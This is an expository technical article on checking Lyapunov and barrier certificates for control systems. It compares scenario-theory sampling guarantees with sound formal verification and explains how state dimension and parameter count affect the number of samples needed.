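# Sampling guarantees versus sound proof for Lyapunov and barrier certificates in high dimensions

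## Safety certificates and the two ways of checking them

In control engineering, a certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system. If it satisfies certain inequalities throughout a region of states, it proves a property of the system's behaviour. Lyapunov functions certify stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen resting point. Barrier certificates certify safety, meaning that the system never enters a forbidden set of states. Other certificates show that the system reaches a goal.

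Engineers can test the inequalities at random states and bound the chance of a violation, or they can prove that the inequalities hold throughout the region. Testing usually takes little computation but leaves some risk that the certificate is wrong. A proof removes that risk, but it can require too much computation when the system has many variables.

### Systems, states and closed loops

A dynamical system is anything that changes over time according to a rule. Its state is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, and the length of that list is the state dimension, n. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running example a car on a race track with n = 5: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate.

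In discrete time the system moves in steps. A function f gives the next state from the current state x and a control input u, such as an acceleration. A controller π picks the input by looking at the state, so u = π(x). Putting the controller into the dynamics gives the closed loop:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))) = g(x(k))

If the controller is a neural network, g contains the whole network, so any claim about the closed loop is partly a claim about the network's behavior at untested states.

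### The Lyapunov and barrier inequalities

Call the resting point x\*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the discrete-time Lyapunov conditions for a function V and some constant κ, which can be taken between 0 and 1:

- V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) at every state

V behaves like stored energy that the system loses at each step. Applying the decrease condition k times gives V(x(k)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵏ V(x(0)), so V(x(k)) shrinks to zero as k grows. If V is continuous and the region is bounded, the state must then converge to x\*, because V is zero only there.

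The argument needs a region that trajectories cannot leave, because the inequality is useful only where it holds. Li and colleagues use the states in a box where V is below a threshold ρ. If V decreases from each of these states and the next state is still in the box, then V is also below ρ at the next state, so that state is in the region too. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the trajectory never leaves the region.

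For safety, the conditions on a barrier certificate B are just as short. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, give them as follows, crediting the theorem to work by Prajna and Jadbabaie from 2004:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0

A trajectory starts with B at or below zero, and no step can raise B above zero. B is above zero at every unsafe state, so the trajectory never reaches one.

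The condition is looser for a system that only has to stay safe for T steps. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) lets the certificate rise along a trajectory, provided each step adds less than 1/T of the gap between the certificate's highest value on the initial set and its lowest value on the unsafe set. The total rise over T steps is then smaller than the gap.

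Wang and colleagues explain that a certificate is useful because it replaces a condition on trajectories with a condition on individual states. Rather than reason about infinitely long runs of the system, one only has to look one step ahead from every state in the region.

### A two-state example

"Every state" is where the difficulty lies, and a small system is enough to show it. Rickard and colleagues use this one as a benchmark:

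x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) − 0.05 x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.05 x₁(k) + 0.95 x₂(k)

Its resting point is the origin. A natural Lyapunov candidate is a quadratic function:

V(x) = a x₁² + b x₁x₂ + c x₂²

The state dimension is n = 2, because two numbers describe the system. The number of decision variables, d, is 3, because an optimizer looking for a certificate can adjust a, b and c. Written out, the requirement that V decrease becomes

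(0.05b + 0.0025c) x₁² + (−0.1a − 0.0525b + 0.095c) x₁x₂ + (0.0025a − 0.0475b − 0.0975c) x₂² < 0

for every pair (x₁, x₂) other than the origin. The optimizer chooses a, b and c once, and the choice then has to work for all the states.

An obvious first guess is a = c = 1 and b = 0, which makes V the squared distance from the origin. The left-hand side becomes 0.0025x₁² − 0.005x₁x₂ − 0.095x₂², which is negative, as required, at most states. At (1, 0), however, it is positive: the next state is (1, 0.05), so V rises from 1 to 1.0025. The states where V rises form a thin double wedge around the x₁ axis and fill about 10 percent of any disc centred on the origin. The system is stable, so the failure is due to this choice of V.

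Changing b to −1 repairs it. The left-hand side then simplifies to −0.0475(x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂²), which is −0.0475V, so each step multiplies V by exactly 0.9525 from any state. The algebra covers infinitely many states, which no finite set of test points could do.

Although n and d often grow together, n does not determine d. A full quadratic in n variables has n(n+1)/2 coefficients, so ten state variables give d = 55. But a neural network certificate for this same two-state system could have four adjustable weights or four thousand.

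### Testing at random states

The sampling approach draws N states independently from a probability distribution and checks the inequalities at each. If all of them pass, the result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with confidence 1 − β, a new random sample violates the inequalities with probability at most ε. The bound ε is called the violation level. The confidence parameter, β, is the probability of drawing a set of samples for which that bound is false.

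The faulty candidate above shows how the two differ. Twenty points drawn uniformly from the disc all miss the wedge about 11 percent of the time, and the test then finds no violation. With 100 points, this happens about twice in 100,000 attempts. In general, if a fixed candidate fails at a random point with probability greater than ε, then the probability that N independent samples reveal no violation is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this expression equal to β gives the relation between N, ε and β. The formula applies only if the candidate was chosen before the samples were drawn. If the same samples also helped to choose the certificate, a correct guarantee needs a stronger result, such as the scenario bound from randomized optimization.

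β is the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, while ε limits how often the certificate can fail on new runs. Making β much smaller raises ε only slightly. In a direct test of their benchmark with 1,000 trajectories, none of them unsafe, Rickard and colleagues obtained ε = 0.011 at β = 0.00001. By the same formula, making β another 100,000 times smaller would raise ε to about 0.023. No choice of β brings ε down to zero. At 99.999 percent confidence, the guarantee still allows a failure in roughly one run out of ninety, though a reader could easily take that figure to mean that the system is 99.999 percent safe.

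The violation probability also depends on whether the tester samples states or trajectories. The wedge holds about a tenth of the states in the disc, but this system spirals around the origin, making half a turn in about 71 steps, so every 100-step trajectory that starts away from the origin passes through the wedge. The same faulty candidate therefore has a violation probability of 0.1 for random states and 1 for random trajectories. The stability proof uses the inequality at each state a trajectory visits, so a small ε for single states does not guarantee a small ε for whole trajectories. Rickard and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling trajectories and checking the decrease condition along each one. Their ε then bounds the chance that the certificate fails on a new trajectory from the same distribution.

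### Proving the inequality everywhere

A verifier searches for a counterexample, a state in the region where the inequality fails. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a proof covers every admissible input, while a test covers only one. Verification tools include SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution, and branch and bound, which splits the region into smaller and smaller boxes.

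A verifier is sound if it never accepts a certificate whose inequalities fail somewhere in the region, and complete if it eventually accepts every valid certificate. Neither property implies the other. A program that rejects every certificate is sound but not complete. Random testing accepts every valid certificate, because no sample can violate its inequalities, but it is not sound because it also accepts some invalid ones.

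In practice, users insist on soundness but accept that a time limit can make a verifier incomplete. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe can report that a property is verified, falsified or unknown. It starts with a quick search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes sound bounds on the relevant expression over the whole box. If these bounds are too loose to settle whether the property holds, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the pieces. If time runs out first, it reports "unknown", which isn't evidence against the certificate, because a valid certificate may take longer to check than the time limit allows.

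A proof of this kind also needs a formula for g. Rickard and colleagues point out that a deterministic certificate requires complete knowledge of the dynamics, which may not be available for many real systems. Sampling needs only trajectories, which can come from a simulator or the physical system. Even when a model exists, the proof applies only to the model and doesn't show that the physical system matches it.

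### Why learned controllers make the choice matter

Algebra was enough to settle the two-state example, but neural networks offer no such shortcut. Training typically minimises an average penalty for breaking the inequalities over a finite set of sampled states. A penalty of zero means only that the inequalities hold at those states, which leaves the kind of gap that the wedge illustrates. Wang and colleagues write that learned certificates "carry no guarantee" because of approximation errors, and they warn that a certificate must be reliable even where training data are sparse.

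*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) proves that a two-state system is stable within a circle of radius 100, using a network with just four trained weights. The system runs in continuous time, so the time derivative of the Lyapunov function V must be negative. The first trained candidate met the Lyapunov conditions at all the random sample points, but an SMT solver then found a state where V failed to decrease. The researchers added that state to the samples and retrained, and the solver found a different bad state. Only the third network passed, with a proof for the whole disc. Since even a network this small failed verification twice, meeting the conditions at every training sample is weak evidence on its own that a larger network is valid.

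Later work suggests that this is common. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training a certificate and verifying it, often needs many rounds before it verifies a candidate. Each round can take up to 1,000 passes through the training data. The number of rounds does not show how large the bad regions were, and some may have been tiny. Even tiny regions matter a great deal if the inequality must hold everywhere, though they matter little if a small ε is acceptable.

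A middle option between random testing and proof is to use gradient-based optimization to search for violations. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) compares this empirical check with formal verification. Formal verification gives the strongest result but can be hard to scale. The gradient search scales better, but on the hardest system in the study, which has 12 state variables, the learned solution failed even that check. A search that finds no violations does not prove that none exist, and because it does not sample points at random, it does not provide an ε either.

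Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a standard method in which an imprecise learner proposes a certificate from finitely many points and a formal verifier checks it over the entire domain. He also mentions an alternative, developed to improve scalability and to handle systems without a model, that drops the SMT solver and uses the training samples to derive a PAC guarantee for the finished certificate.

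## What the scenario theorem guarantees and why state dimension does not appear

The scenario theorem gives a guarantee for a certificate that an optimizer has fitted to the same N random states used to test it. The theorem relates N, the violation level ε and the confidence parameter β to the number of decision variables d, and the state dimension n does not appear in it.

### Three versions of one design problem

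Let θ stand for the d parameters of the certificate, and let f(θ, x) measure how badly the certificate breaks its inequalities at state x, so that f(θ, x) ≤ 0 means they all hold there. The optimizer minimizes some linear objective J(θ). Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, compare three programs of this kind:

| Program | Minimize | Subject to |
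|---|---|---|
| Robust | J(θ) | f(θ, x) ≤ 0 at every state x |
| Chance-constrained | J(θ) | f(θ, x) ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − ε at a random state x |
| Scenario | J(θ) | f(θ, xᵢ) ≤ 0 at N random states x₁, …, x_N |

Any solution of the robust program is a valid certificate, but the program has infinitely many constraints, which can make it intractable even when each constraint is convex. The chance-constrained program allows failures with total probability up to ε, but the parameters that meet this looser condition need not form a convex set, so it is also usually hard to solve exactly. The scenario program is an ordinary convex program with N constraints, which standard solvers can handle.

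In the two-state example, θ = (a, b, c), the three coefficients of the quadratic V. Suppose V must be at least x₁² + x₂² and must shrink by at least 4 percent at each step, and the optimizer minimizes a + c. The sampled state (1, 0) then contributes the constraints a ≥ 1 and 0.04a + 0.05b + 0.0025c ≤ 0. The theorem requires convexity only in the parameters, and both constraints are linear in a, b and c, although V is quadratic in the state. They would still be linear if the dynamics were nonlinear, because for a given state x, the next state g(x) is a fixed list of numbers and V(g(x)) is a weighted sum of a, b and c.

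The scenario program is the robust program with nearly all its constraints deleted. So if the scenario program has no solution, no valid certificate of that form exists. This is the only certain conclusion that sampling provides.

Deleting constraints can also make the optimal value too optimistic. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, give an extreme example that minimizes a single parameter, which must be at least 1,000,000 for one sample in a million and at least 0 for all the rest. The robust optimum is 1,000,000, but a program that may ignore a set of probability slightly above one in a million returns 0. A scenario program can therefore return a better decay rate or success probability than any valid certificate could achieve.

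### The bound and the sample counts

The form of the theorem now in use dates from 2008, when Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved the following. Draw N independent samples, solve the scenario program, and call its solution θ\*. The probability of drawing samples for which θ\* has a violation probability above ε is at most

β = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

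where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The sum has a familiar meaning: it is the chance that a coin which lands heads with probability ε shows fewer than d heads in N tosses. With d = 1 only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, which is the formula for a fixed candidate. Each further parameter adds a term and raises the number of samples required.

For planning, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler count that is always sufficient:

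N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

With ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁹, the bound (1 − ε)ᴺ for a fixed certificate that passes at every sample falls to β at about 20,700 samples. If an optimizer used the samples to choose 50 parameters, the simpler formula gives 2,000 × (20.7 + 50), or about 141,000 samples. Solving the binomial sum numerically gives about 105,000, so the simpler formula overestimates the number needed by roughly a third.

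Neither count contains n. They are the same for a pendulum with two state variables and an aircraft model with twelve. A regular grid behaves very differently, as Calafiore and Campi point out, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the sampled set. Ten points per axis means 100 points for the pendulum and a trillion for the aircraft. (With a full quadratic certificate, n does come back through d.)

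With 50 parameters, lowering β from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ raises the simpler count only from about 141,000 to about 183,000, but dividing ε by ten multiplies the count by ten.

### Why a few samples determine the answer

Campi and Garatti illustrate their theorem with 1,650 random points in a plane and the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains them all. The strip's three parameters are its slope, height and width. In general, three of the points determine the strip, and deleting the other 1,647 would leave it unchanged. The constraints imposed by these three points are called support constraints, meaning constraints whose removal changes the solution. The theorem guarantees, with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, that the strip contains at least 99 percent of the distribution that produced the points, whatever that distribution is.

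A convex program with d decision variables has at most d support constraints. Calafiore and Campi proved this in 2005 with a geometric construction, but a shorter argument uses Helly's theorem, which states that if finitely many convex sets in d-dimensional space have no point in common, then some d + 1 of them have no point in common. The argument applies the theorem to the N constraint sets together with the convex set of all parameter choices that score better than the optimum. These sets share no point, because no choice that satisfies every constraint scores better than the optimum. So some d + 1 of them share no point, and the better-scoring set must be among them, because the optimum lies in all the others. The remaining sets are at most d constraints that by themselves rule out any improvement. Removing a constraint outside this group therefore cannot improve the score.

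Wang and Jungers (2022), in *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach*, extend the count to the robust program. Even with infinitely many constraints, a well-chosen group of d constraints gives an optimal value arbitrarily close to the true one. The robust program is hard because the right d states are hard to find, and random sampling may miss them.

Because at most d constraints can be support constraints, the average violation probability of a solution computed from N samples is at most d/(N + 1). This average is the chance that the solution violates the constraint from one more sample. It can do so only if the extra constraint is a support constraint of the problem with all N + 1 samples, and at most d of those N + 1 constraints are. All the samples come from the same distribution, so the extra constraint is no more likely than any other to be one of these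 d, and the chance of a violation is at most d/(N + 1).

The state dimension n does not appear in the guarantee because the proof uses the samples only through the constraints they place on θ. Each constraint is a set in the same d-dimensional space, whether the sampled state has two coordinates or two thousand.

However, reaching high confidence from the average alone requires many samples. Calafiore and Campi needed d/(εβ) − 1, which is about 50 trillion for 50 parameters at the levels above. A year later, *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) gave a much more efficient bound. The 2008 theorem improved on that bound, reducing the sample count from 8,675 to 2,942 for ten parameters with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵.

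Campi and Garatti first derive the exact distribution of the violation probability for problems that always have exactly d support constraints. Suppose the solution based on a particular group of d samples has violation probability v. That group supports the full problem only if the other N − d samples all satisfy the solution, which has probability (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. Exactly one of the C(N, d) possible groups is the supporting one, so these probabilities, averaged over v, must add up to 1. This holds for every N only if the probability that v is at most α equals αᵈ. Integrating over values of v above ε then gives the binomial sum. The bound is an equality for these problems, so no general bound can be tighter. For problems with fewer support constraints, the probability of a violation above ε is at most the same sum. The proof for them shifts each constraint by a small random amount, applies a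 version of the same argument, and lets the shifts shrink to zero.

### What the theorem assumes

The samples must be independent, and successive states along one trajectory are not, because each determines the next. A thousand simulated runs of 100 steps each therefore provide a thousand independent samples of whole runs, not 100,000 independent states.

The samples must also all come from one fixed distribution. This excludes training loops like that of Abate and colleagues, which add the verifier's counterexamples to the data, because those states are selected where the certificate fails rather than drawn at random. Engineers can still use such a loop to find a good certificate, but they need fresh random samples to obtain ε.

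Calafiore and Campi note that the theorem uses the same distribution to generate the samples and to measure the violations. The theorem holds for any distribution, including an unknown one, but the resulting ε applies only to that distribution. Suppose an engineer samples a box of states uniformly and the certificate fails on 0.05 percent of its volume. If the real system spends a tenth of its time in that region, the certificate meets ε = 0.001 under the uniform distribution but fails a tenth of the time in use.

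The guarantee also covers only the optimum of the scenario program, not every θ that satisfies the N sampled constraints. This matters for certificates because an engineer often wants any valid certificate and has no natural objective to minimize. If the solver stops at the first θ that satisfies all the sampled constraints, the theorem does not apply. If several solutions tie for the optimum, the engineer has to choose between them by a fixed rule, such as taking the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

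According to Wang and Jungers, the theorem also requires a unique solution and either a set of permitted parameters with a nonempty interior or constraints that avoid certain degenerate arrangements. They warn that some control problems violate these last conditions.

The theorem's demanding assumption is convexity. Campi and colleagues call it the only structure the theorem requires to connect the sampled constraints with the unseen ones, and without it the limit on the number of support constraints no longer holds. For example, a problem with one parameter might minimize θ ≥ 0 subject to ten constraints, each of which forbids an interval slightly longer than 1. If the intervals together block everything from 0 up to 10, the optimum is 10, but removing any one constraint opens a gap where θ can take a smaller value. All ten are therefore support constraints, even though d = 1. A thousand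 such intervals would produce a thousand support constraints, and the set-one-aside argument would give no useful bound.

### Two remedies for neural certificates

A neural network is convex in its weights only in special cases. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by weights and applies a nonlinear function, so the weights that satisfy a constraint on V at a sampled state can form very irregular regions. Researchers have found two ways to recover a guarantee.

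If the last layer of a network has no nonlinear activation and all the earlier layers are frozen, V is linear in the remaining weights. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses this for systems that random noise disturbs continuously. The certificate must be at least 0 everywhere, at most 1 on the initial set and at least L on the unsafe set, and its expected value must fall along trajectories until they reach the goal or the unsafe set. If these conditions hold, the system reaches the goal while avoiding the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/L. The expected rate of change is a linear combination of V's derivatives, so it is also linear in the final-layer weights. Maximizing L with the conditions imposed at N sampled states is therefore a linear program, and the simpler sample count applies.

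Freezing the earlier layers can greatly reduce d. A certificate network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,751 adjustable weights and biases, but only 51 are in the final layer. Adding state variables enlarges the first layer and leaves the final one unchanged, so d does not depend on n in this design. Kong and colleagues point out that the theorem stops applying if the earlier layers or the controller also become decision variables. For the same reason, the linear program should use new random states, because states that had already influenced the frozen layers would have affected far more than 51 parameters.

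The frozen layers supply 50 fixed functions, and it may be that no weighted sum of them satisfies the constraints at all the samples. The linear program then has no solution, and the engineer has to retrain those layers and draw new samples.

**Using a compression set.** The other remedy keeps every weight adjustable and replaces d with the size of a compression set, which the user observes after training. A compression set is a subset of the samples from which the algorithm would return the same certificate as it does from all of them. In a convex program the support constraints usually form such a set, so its size is at most d. For a neural network nobody knows the size in advance, but a suitable algorithm can output it.

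Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, prove the corresponding bound. If the compression set contains k of the N samples, with k below N, then with confidence 1 − β the violation probability is at most the value of ε that solves

(β/N) Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᴺ = 1, summed over m from k to N − 1

If k = N, the bound is 1 and carries no information. Otherwise ε is roughly k/N plus a margin that shrinks as N grows. With β = 10⁻⁹ and a compression set of 50, ε is about 0.0057 for 20,000 samples, and reaching 0.001 takes about 114,000. A convex program with 50 parameters needs about 105,000 for the same ε, so giving up convexity requires few extra samples if the compression set stays small.

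*Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) shows that the margin can shrink in proportion to 1/√N, as fast as the error in estimating the probability of a single fixed event. It also proves that no valid bound of this kind can go below k/N at any confidence above 50 percent. An algorithm whose compression set always contains a tenth of the data therefore cannot get ε below 0.1, however many samples it uses.

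The bound restricts the algorithm but not the form of the certificate. The main requirement, which Campi and Garatti call preference, is that discarding samples outside the compression set never changes the compression set. The algorithm must also be able to rebuild the same certificate from the compression set alone. Any training samples at which the finished certificate still fails also count toward k. In an example from Garatti and Campi, a compression set of 8 samples and 3 further failures give k = 11.

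Ordinary neural network training gives a compression set nearly as large as the whole data set, because each sample shifts the weights slightly and removing almost any one changes the final network. Rickard and colleagues designed their training algorithm to avoid this. It starts from fixed initial weights and an empty compression set. At each step it looks for samples whose loss is at least as high as the highest loss in the compression set. If the gradient for one of them points away from the direction in which the compression set would move the weights, the algorithm updates the weights using that sample's gradient and adds the sample to the set. Otherwise it takes a step using the compression set alone. The final set therefore contains only samples that were used to update the weights.

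If the final loss is still too high, a second procedure removes the compression set from the data and trains again on the rest. Every removed sample still counts toward k, so a better fit comes with a larger ε. The user learns ε only after training, and it may be too large to be useful.

An engineer with a fast simulator may need neither remedy. A certificate is fixed once training ends, so about 20,700 fresh samples without a violation give ε = 0.001 at β = 10⁻⁹, even if the network has millions of weights. If the test finds a violation, the engineer can retrain and test again on new samples. Allowing for ten such attempts means running each test at β/10, which adds about 2,300 samples per test. The engineer could also keep a certificate that sometimes fails and estimate its violation probability, but this takes far more samples. By the inequality that Calafiore and Campi use, an estimate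 accurate to within 0.001 needs about 10.7 million samples at the same β. The compression bound is most valuable when samples are hard to collect, such as when each one requires running a physical machine, because the same samples can be used for both training and the guarantee.

### Sampled states and sampled trajectories

The theorems apply to both single states and whole trajectories. Kong and colleagues sample states, and their theorem allows for a violating set, a region of probability at most ε where the certificate's inequalities may fail. They state explicitly that the bound 1 − 1/L on the chance of success holds if the inequalities are also true inside that region. The sampled result therefore does not, by itself, bound the probability that a run of the system fails.

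The wedge in the two-state example held a tenth of the states and affected every run, but a far smaller violating set can do the same. The two-state system multiplies areas by 0.9525 at each step, so after 100 steps, all runs that started in a given disc lie in an ellipse with less than 1 percent of the disc's area. A certificate could fail at every state in that ellipse, and so affect every run from the disc, yet have a violation probability below 0.01 for states drawn uniformly from the disc. Multiplying ε by the number of steps bounds the probability that a run meets a violation only if the states at each step follow the sampling distribution. In a stable system they don't, because they concentrate near the resting point.

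Ruling out violations entirely would require a further assumption about how much f can change between nearby states, and the number of samples needed would then depend on n.

Rickard and colleagues sample whole trajectories by running the system for T steps from random initial states, which does bound the probability that a new run fails. If the certificate's conditions hold along a new trajectory, that trajectory has the desired property, such as avoiding the unsafe set. A run can therefore fail only if the certificate's conditions fail along it, and with confidence 1 − β the probability that a new run fails is at most ε. The bound needs no assumption about the distribution of later states, because each sample includes those states.

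This ε applies to runs of length T from the same distribution of initial states. It does not cover step T + 1 or an initial state that an adversary picks. Sampling a trajectory also takes more computation than sampling a state. If each run lasts 100 steps, the 20,700 samples for a fixed certificate require about 2 million simulated steps, because each run still counts as one sample.

Once trajectories are available, an engineer can also skip the certificate and count how many runs violate the property. Rickard and colleagues accept this as a valid alternative, but they learn a certificate anyway because it is useful in its own right and could later help in designing a controller.

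## How state dimension affects a scenario guarantee after all

The number of samples needed to bound the probability of a violation does not depend on the state dimension n, which is why Kong and colleagues present sampling as a way to verify high-dimensional systems. However, the gap between such a bound and a proof for every state grows with n.

### Why the scenario solution usually breaks the robust constraint

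Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show the problem in one dimension. Their example has one parameter, θ ≥ −1, and one state variable, x, between 0 and 1. The goal is to maximize θ subject to θ ≤ x at every state. The robust solution is θ = 0, because x can be 0. The scenario program instead returns the smallest sampled x. If x has a continuous distribution, that value is above 0 with probability one, so the solution violates the constraint at every state below it.

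More samples shrink the violating interval. If x is uniform, the interval's average length with N samples is 1/(N + 1), so 999 samples give an average violation probability of 0.001. But the probability that the solution satisfies the constraint everywhere is zero for any N.

The same thing happens in any dimension if the worst states, where f(θ, x) is largest, have probability zero for every θ that satisfies the robust program. One such case is a constraint that is convex in the state, on a region whose boundary has probability zero. To see why, suppose the scenario solution did satisfy the constraint everywhere. It scores at least as well as the robust optimum, so it would have to be the robust optimum. At that optimum the constraint can be tight only at the worst states, and with probability one none of the samples is a worst state. All N sampled constraints would then have slack, and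 the optimizer could have improved its score by moving θ a little further. (This assumes that the robust optimum is unique, and that the constraint, rather than some fixed limit on θ, is what stops the optimizer.)

The two-state example meets the condition when the optimizer minimizes a + c. At the robust optimum, the constraints on V are tight only along one or two lines through the origin. Random points in a disc miss these lines with probability one, so the quadratic that the scenario program returns is almost never a valid Lyapunov function, although its violation probability may be tiny.

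An engineer can avoid this outcome by maximizing the margin by which the certificate satisfies the inequalities at the samples, instead of minimizing a + c. Some unsampled states will still fall short of that margin, but the inequalities fail only where the shortfall exceeds the margin. Ruling out such a shortfall requires a limit on how fast f can change between states.

### The price of a guarantee for every state

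Suppose the certificate satisfies f(θ, x) ≤ −m at all N samples, where m is the margin. Suppose also that f has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Let g(r) be a lower bound on the probability that a random sample lands within distance r of any given state in the region.

If the states that miss the margin have a total probability below g(r), they cannot fill a whole ball of radius r. Every state then has a neighbour within distance r that meets the margin, so f is at most −m + Lr everywhere. With r = m/L this is zero, and the certificate is valid throughout the region. The scenario theorem supplies the required bound on the probability if ε is set to g(m/L). With the simpler sample count from the last section, this gives

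N ≥ (2/g(m/L)) (ln(1/β) + d)

The guarantee no longer includes a violation level. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the confidence parameter remains because the samples are random.

The state dimension n affects the guarantee through g. The volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to rⁿ, so for uniform samples N grows like (L/m)ⁿ. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues derive this exponential growth and suggest that it is inherent in bounding the robust optimum from random samples.

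Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, apply the method to the temperatures of three connected rooms, each between 17 and 30 °C. Their barrier certificate is a quadratic polynomial with ten coefficients, and the program has three other decision variables, so d = 13. The optimizer found a margin of 0.46, and they estimated L as 1.5, so r is about 0.31 °C. A ball of radius r has the least probability when it is centred on a corner of the box, because only an eighth of it lies inside, and this gives g(r) = 6.9 × 10⁻⁶. With β = 1/600, the formula requires 5.6 million samples, and they used 6 million. Random noise disturbs the rooms, so the certificate bounds a probability. With 99 percent confidence, the temperatures stay in the safe range for 15 minutes with probability at least 0.8.

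Now suppose there are ten rooms, with the same margin and Lipschitz constant. A quadratic polynomial then has 66 coefficients, so d = 69, but this increase hardly matters. Only 1/1,024 of a corner ball lies inside the box, and the ball's radius is still 0.31 °C in a box 13 °C wide. As a result, g(r) falls to 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ and N rises to about 10²¹. A computer checking a billion states per second would need about 36,000 years. Rickard and colleagues found the growth prohibitive with only four state variables.

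A tighter bound can reduce the number of samples required without changing how that number grows. Wang and Jungers prove that the bound of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues is not tight. Because a well-chosen group of d states nearly determines the robust optimum, the samples only need to land near each of those states, which takes about ln(d/β)/g(r) samples. For the ten rooms this is about 8 × 10¹⁹, still far too many to draw.

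A regular grid also grows exponentially with the state dimension n, in proportion to τ⁻ⁿ for spacing τ (*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, 2025), but it is usually the better choice if L is known. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, calculate that a spacing of 2r/√n puts every state within r of a grid point. That takes about 51,000 points for the three rooms, instead of 5.6 million, and about 2 × 10¹⁸ for ten rooms. If the same margin holds at all the grid points, the result for a deterministic system is certain, with neither ε nor β. However, the engineer must be able to start the system at each chosen state, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible on a real machine.

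If an engineer knows only f's Lipschitz constant and its values at N points, f could still rise above zero in any large enough gap between those points. The number of points needed to fill the gaps grows exponentially with n, whether or not the engineer chooses them at random. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use fewer samples by spacing them more widely deep inside the safe set, where the certificate has a larger margin, but their bound for random samples still grows exponentially with n.

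The guarantee depends on the dimension of the sampled space, which can exceed the state dimension n. When Salamati and colleagues design a controller as well as a certificate, they sample control inputs along with states, so the exponent becomes n plus the number of inputs.

The result also depends on L being a true upper bound. Salamati and colleagues estimated theirs from data, by fitting a distribution to the steepest slopes they observed between pairs of states. If the estimate had been 1.8 instead of 1.5, their six million samples would have been too few to establish the result. Mulagaleti and Del Prete also suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics from sampled pairs, but note that the largest slope found this way is only a lower bound on it.

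Knowing more about the system can remove the exponential growth in the data needed. Samari and colleagues describe methods that use the system's structure and may need data from only one trajectory. For example, if the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state and there is no noise, ten linearly independent states and their successors determine the whole matrix for a ten-state system. Another useful property is monotonicity, which means that if one initial state is at least as large as another in every coordinate, their trajectories keep that order. Bounds on two trajectories then also bound the ones between them. These methods give results for every state, but only for systems known to have the required structure.

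### More state variables usually mean more parameters

Accepting a violation level above zero avoids the exponential sample count, but the number of samples then depends on d, which often grows with n. A polynomial of degree at most k in n variables has C(n + k, k) coefficients. For ten states and degree two, that is 66, made up of the 55 squares and products counted earlier, ten linear terms and a constant. Degree four gives 1,001 coefficients. The last column below gives the sample count from the simpler formula, with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁹.

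| State variables | Coefficients, degree 2 | Coefficients, degree 4 | Samples needed, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 71,000 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 | 2.0 million |
| 20 | 231 | 10,626 | 21 million |
| 100 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 | 9.2 billion |

For a fixed degree, the number of coefficients grows polynomially with the number of state variables. Doubling the number of state variables multiplies the number of coefficients in a degree-four polynomial by less than 16, but it roughly squares the number of samples needed for a guarantee over all states. If a harder system also needs a higher degree, the growth can be exponential again. For example, a polynomial of degree ten in ten variables has 184,756 coefficients.

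The samples also have to fit into an optimization problem. With ten states and degree four, each inequality contributes about 2 million constraints on 1,001 coefficients. Storing these constraints in double precision takes about 16 gigabytes, which is feasible but no longer trivial. With 100 states, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ numbers to store.

Kong and colleagues keep d from growing with n by optimizing only the last layer of a network. But d still grows if a larger system needs a wider last layer for a valid certificate to exist.

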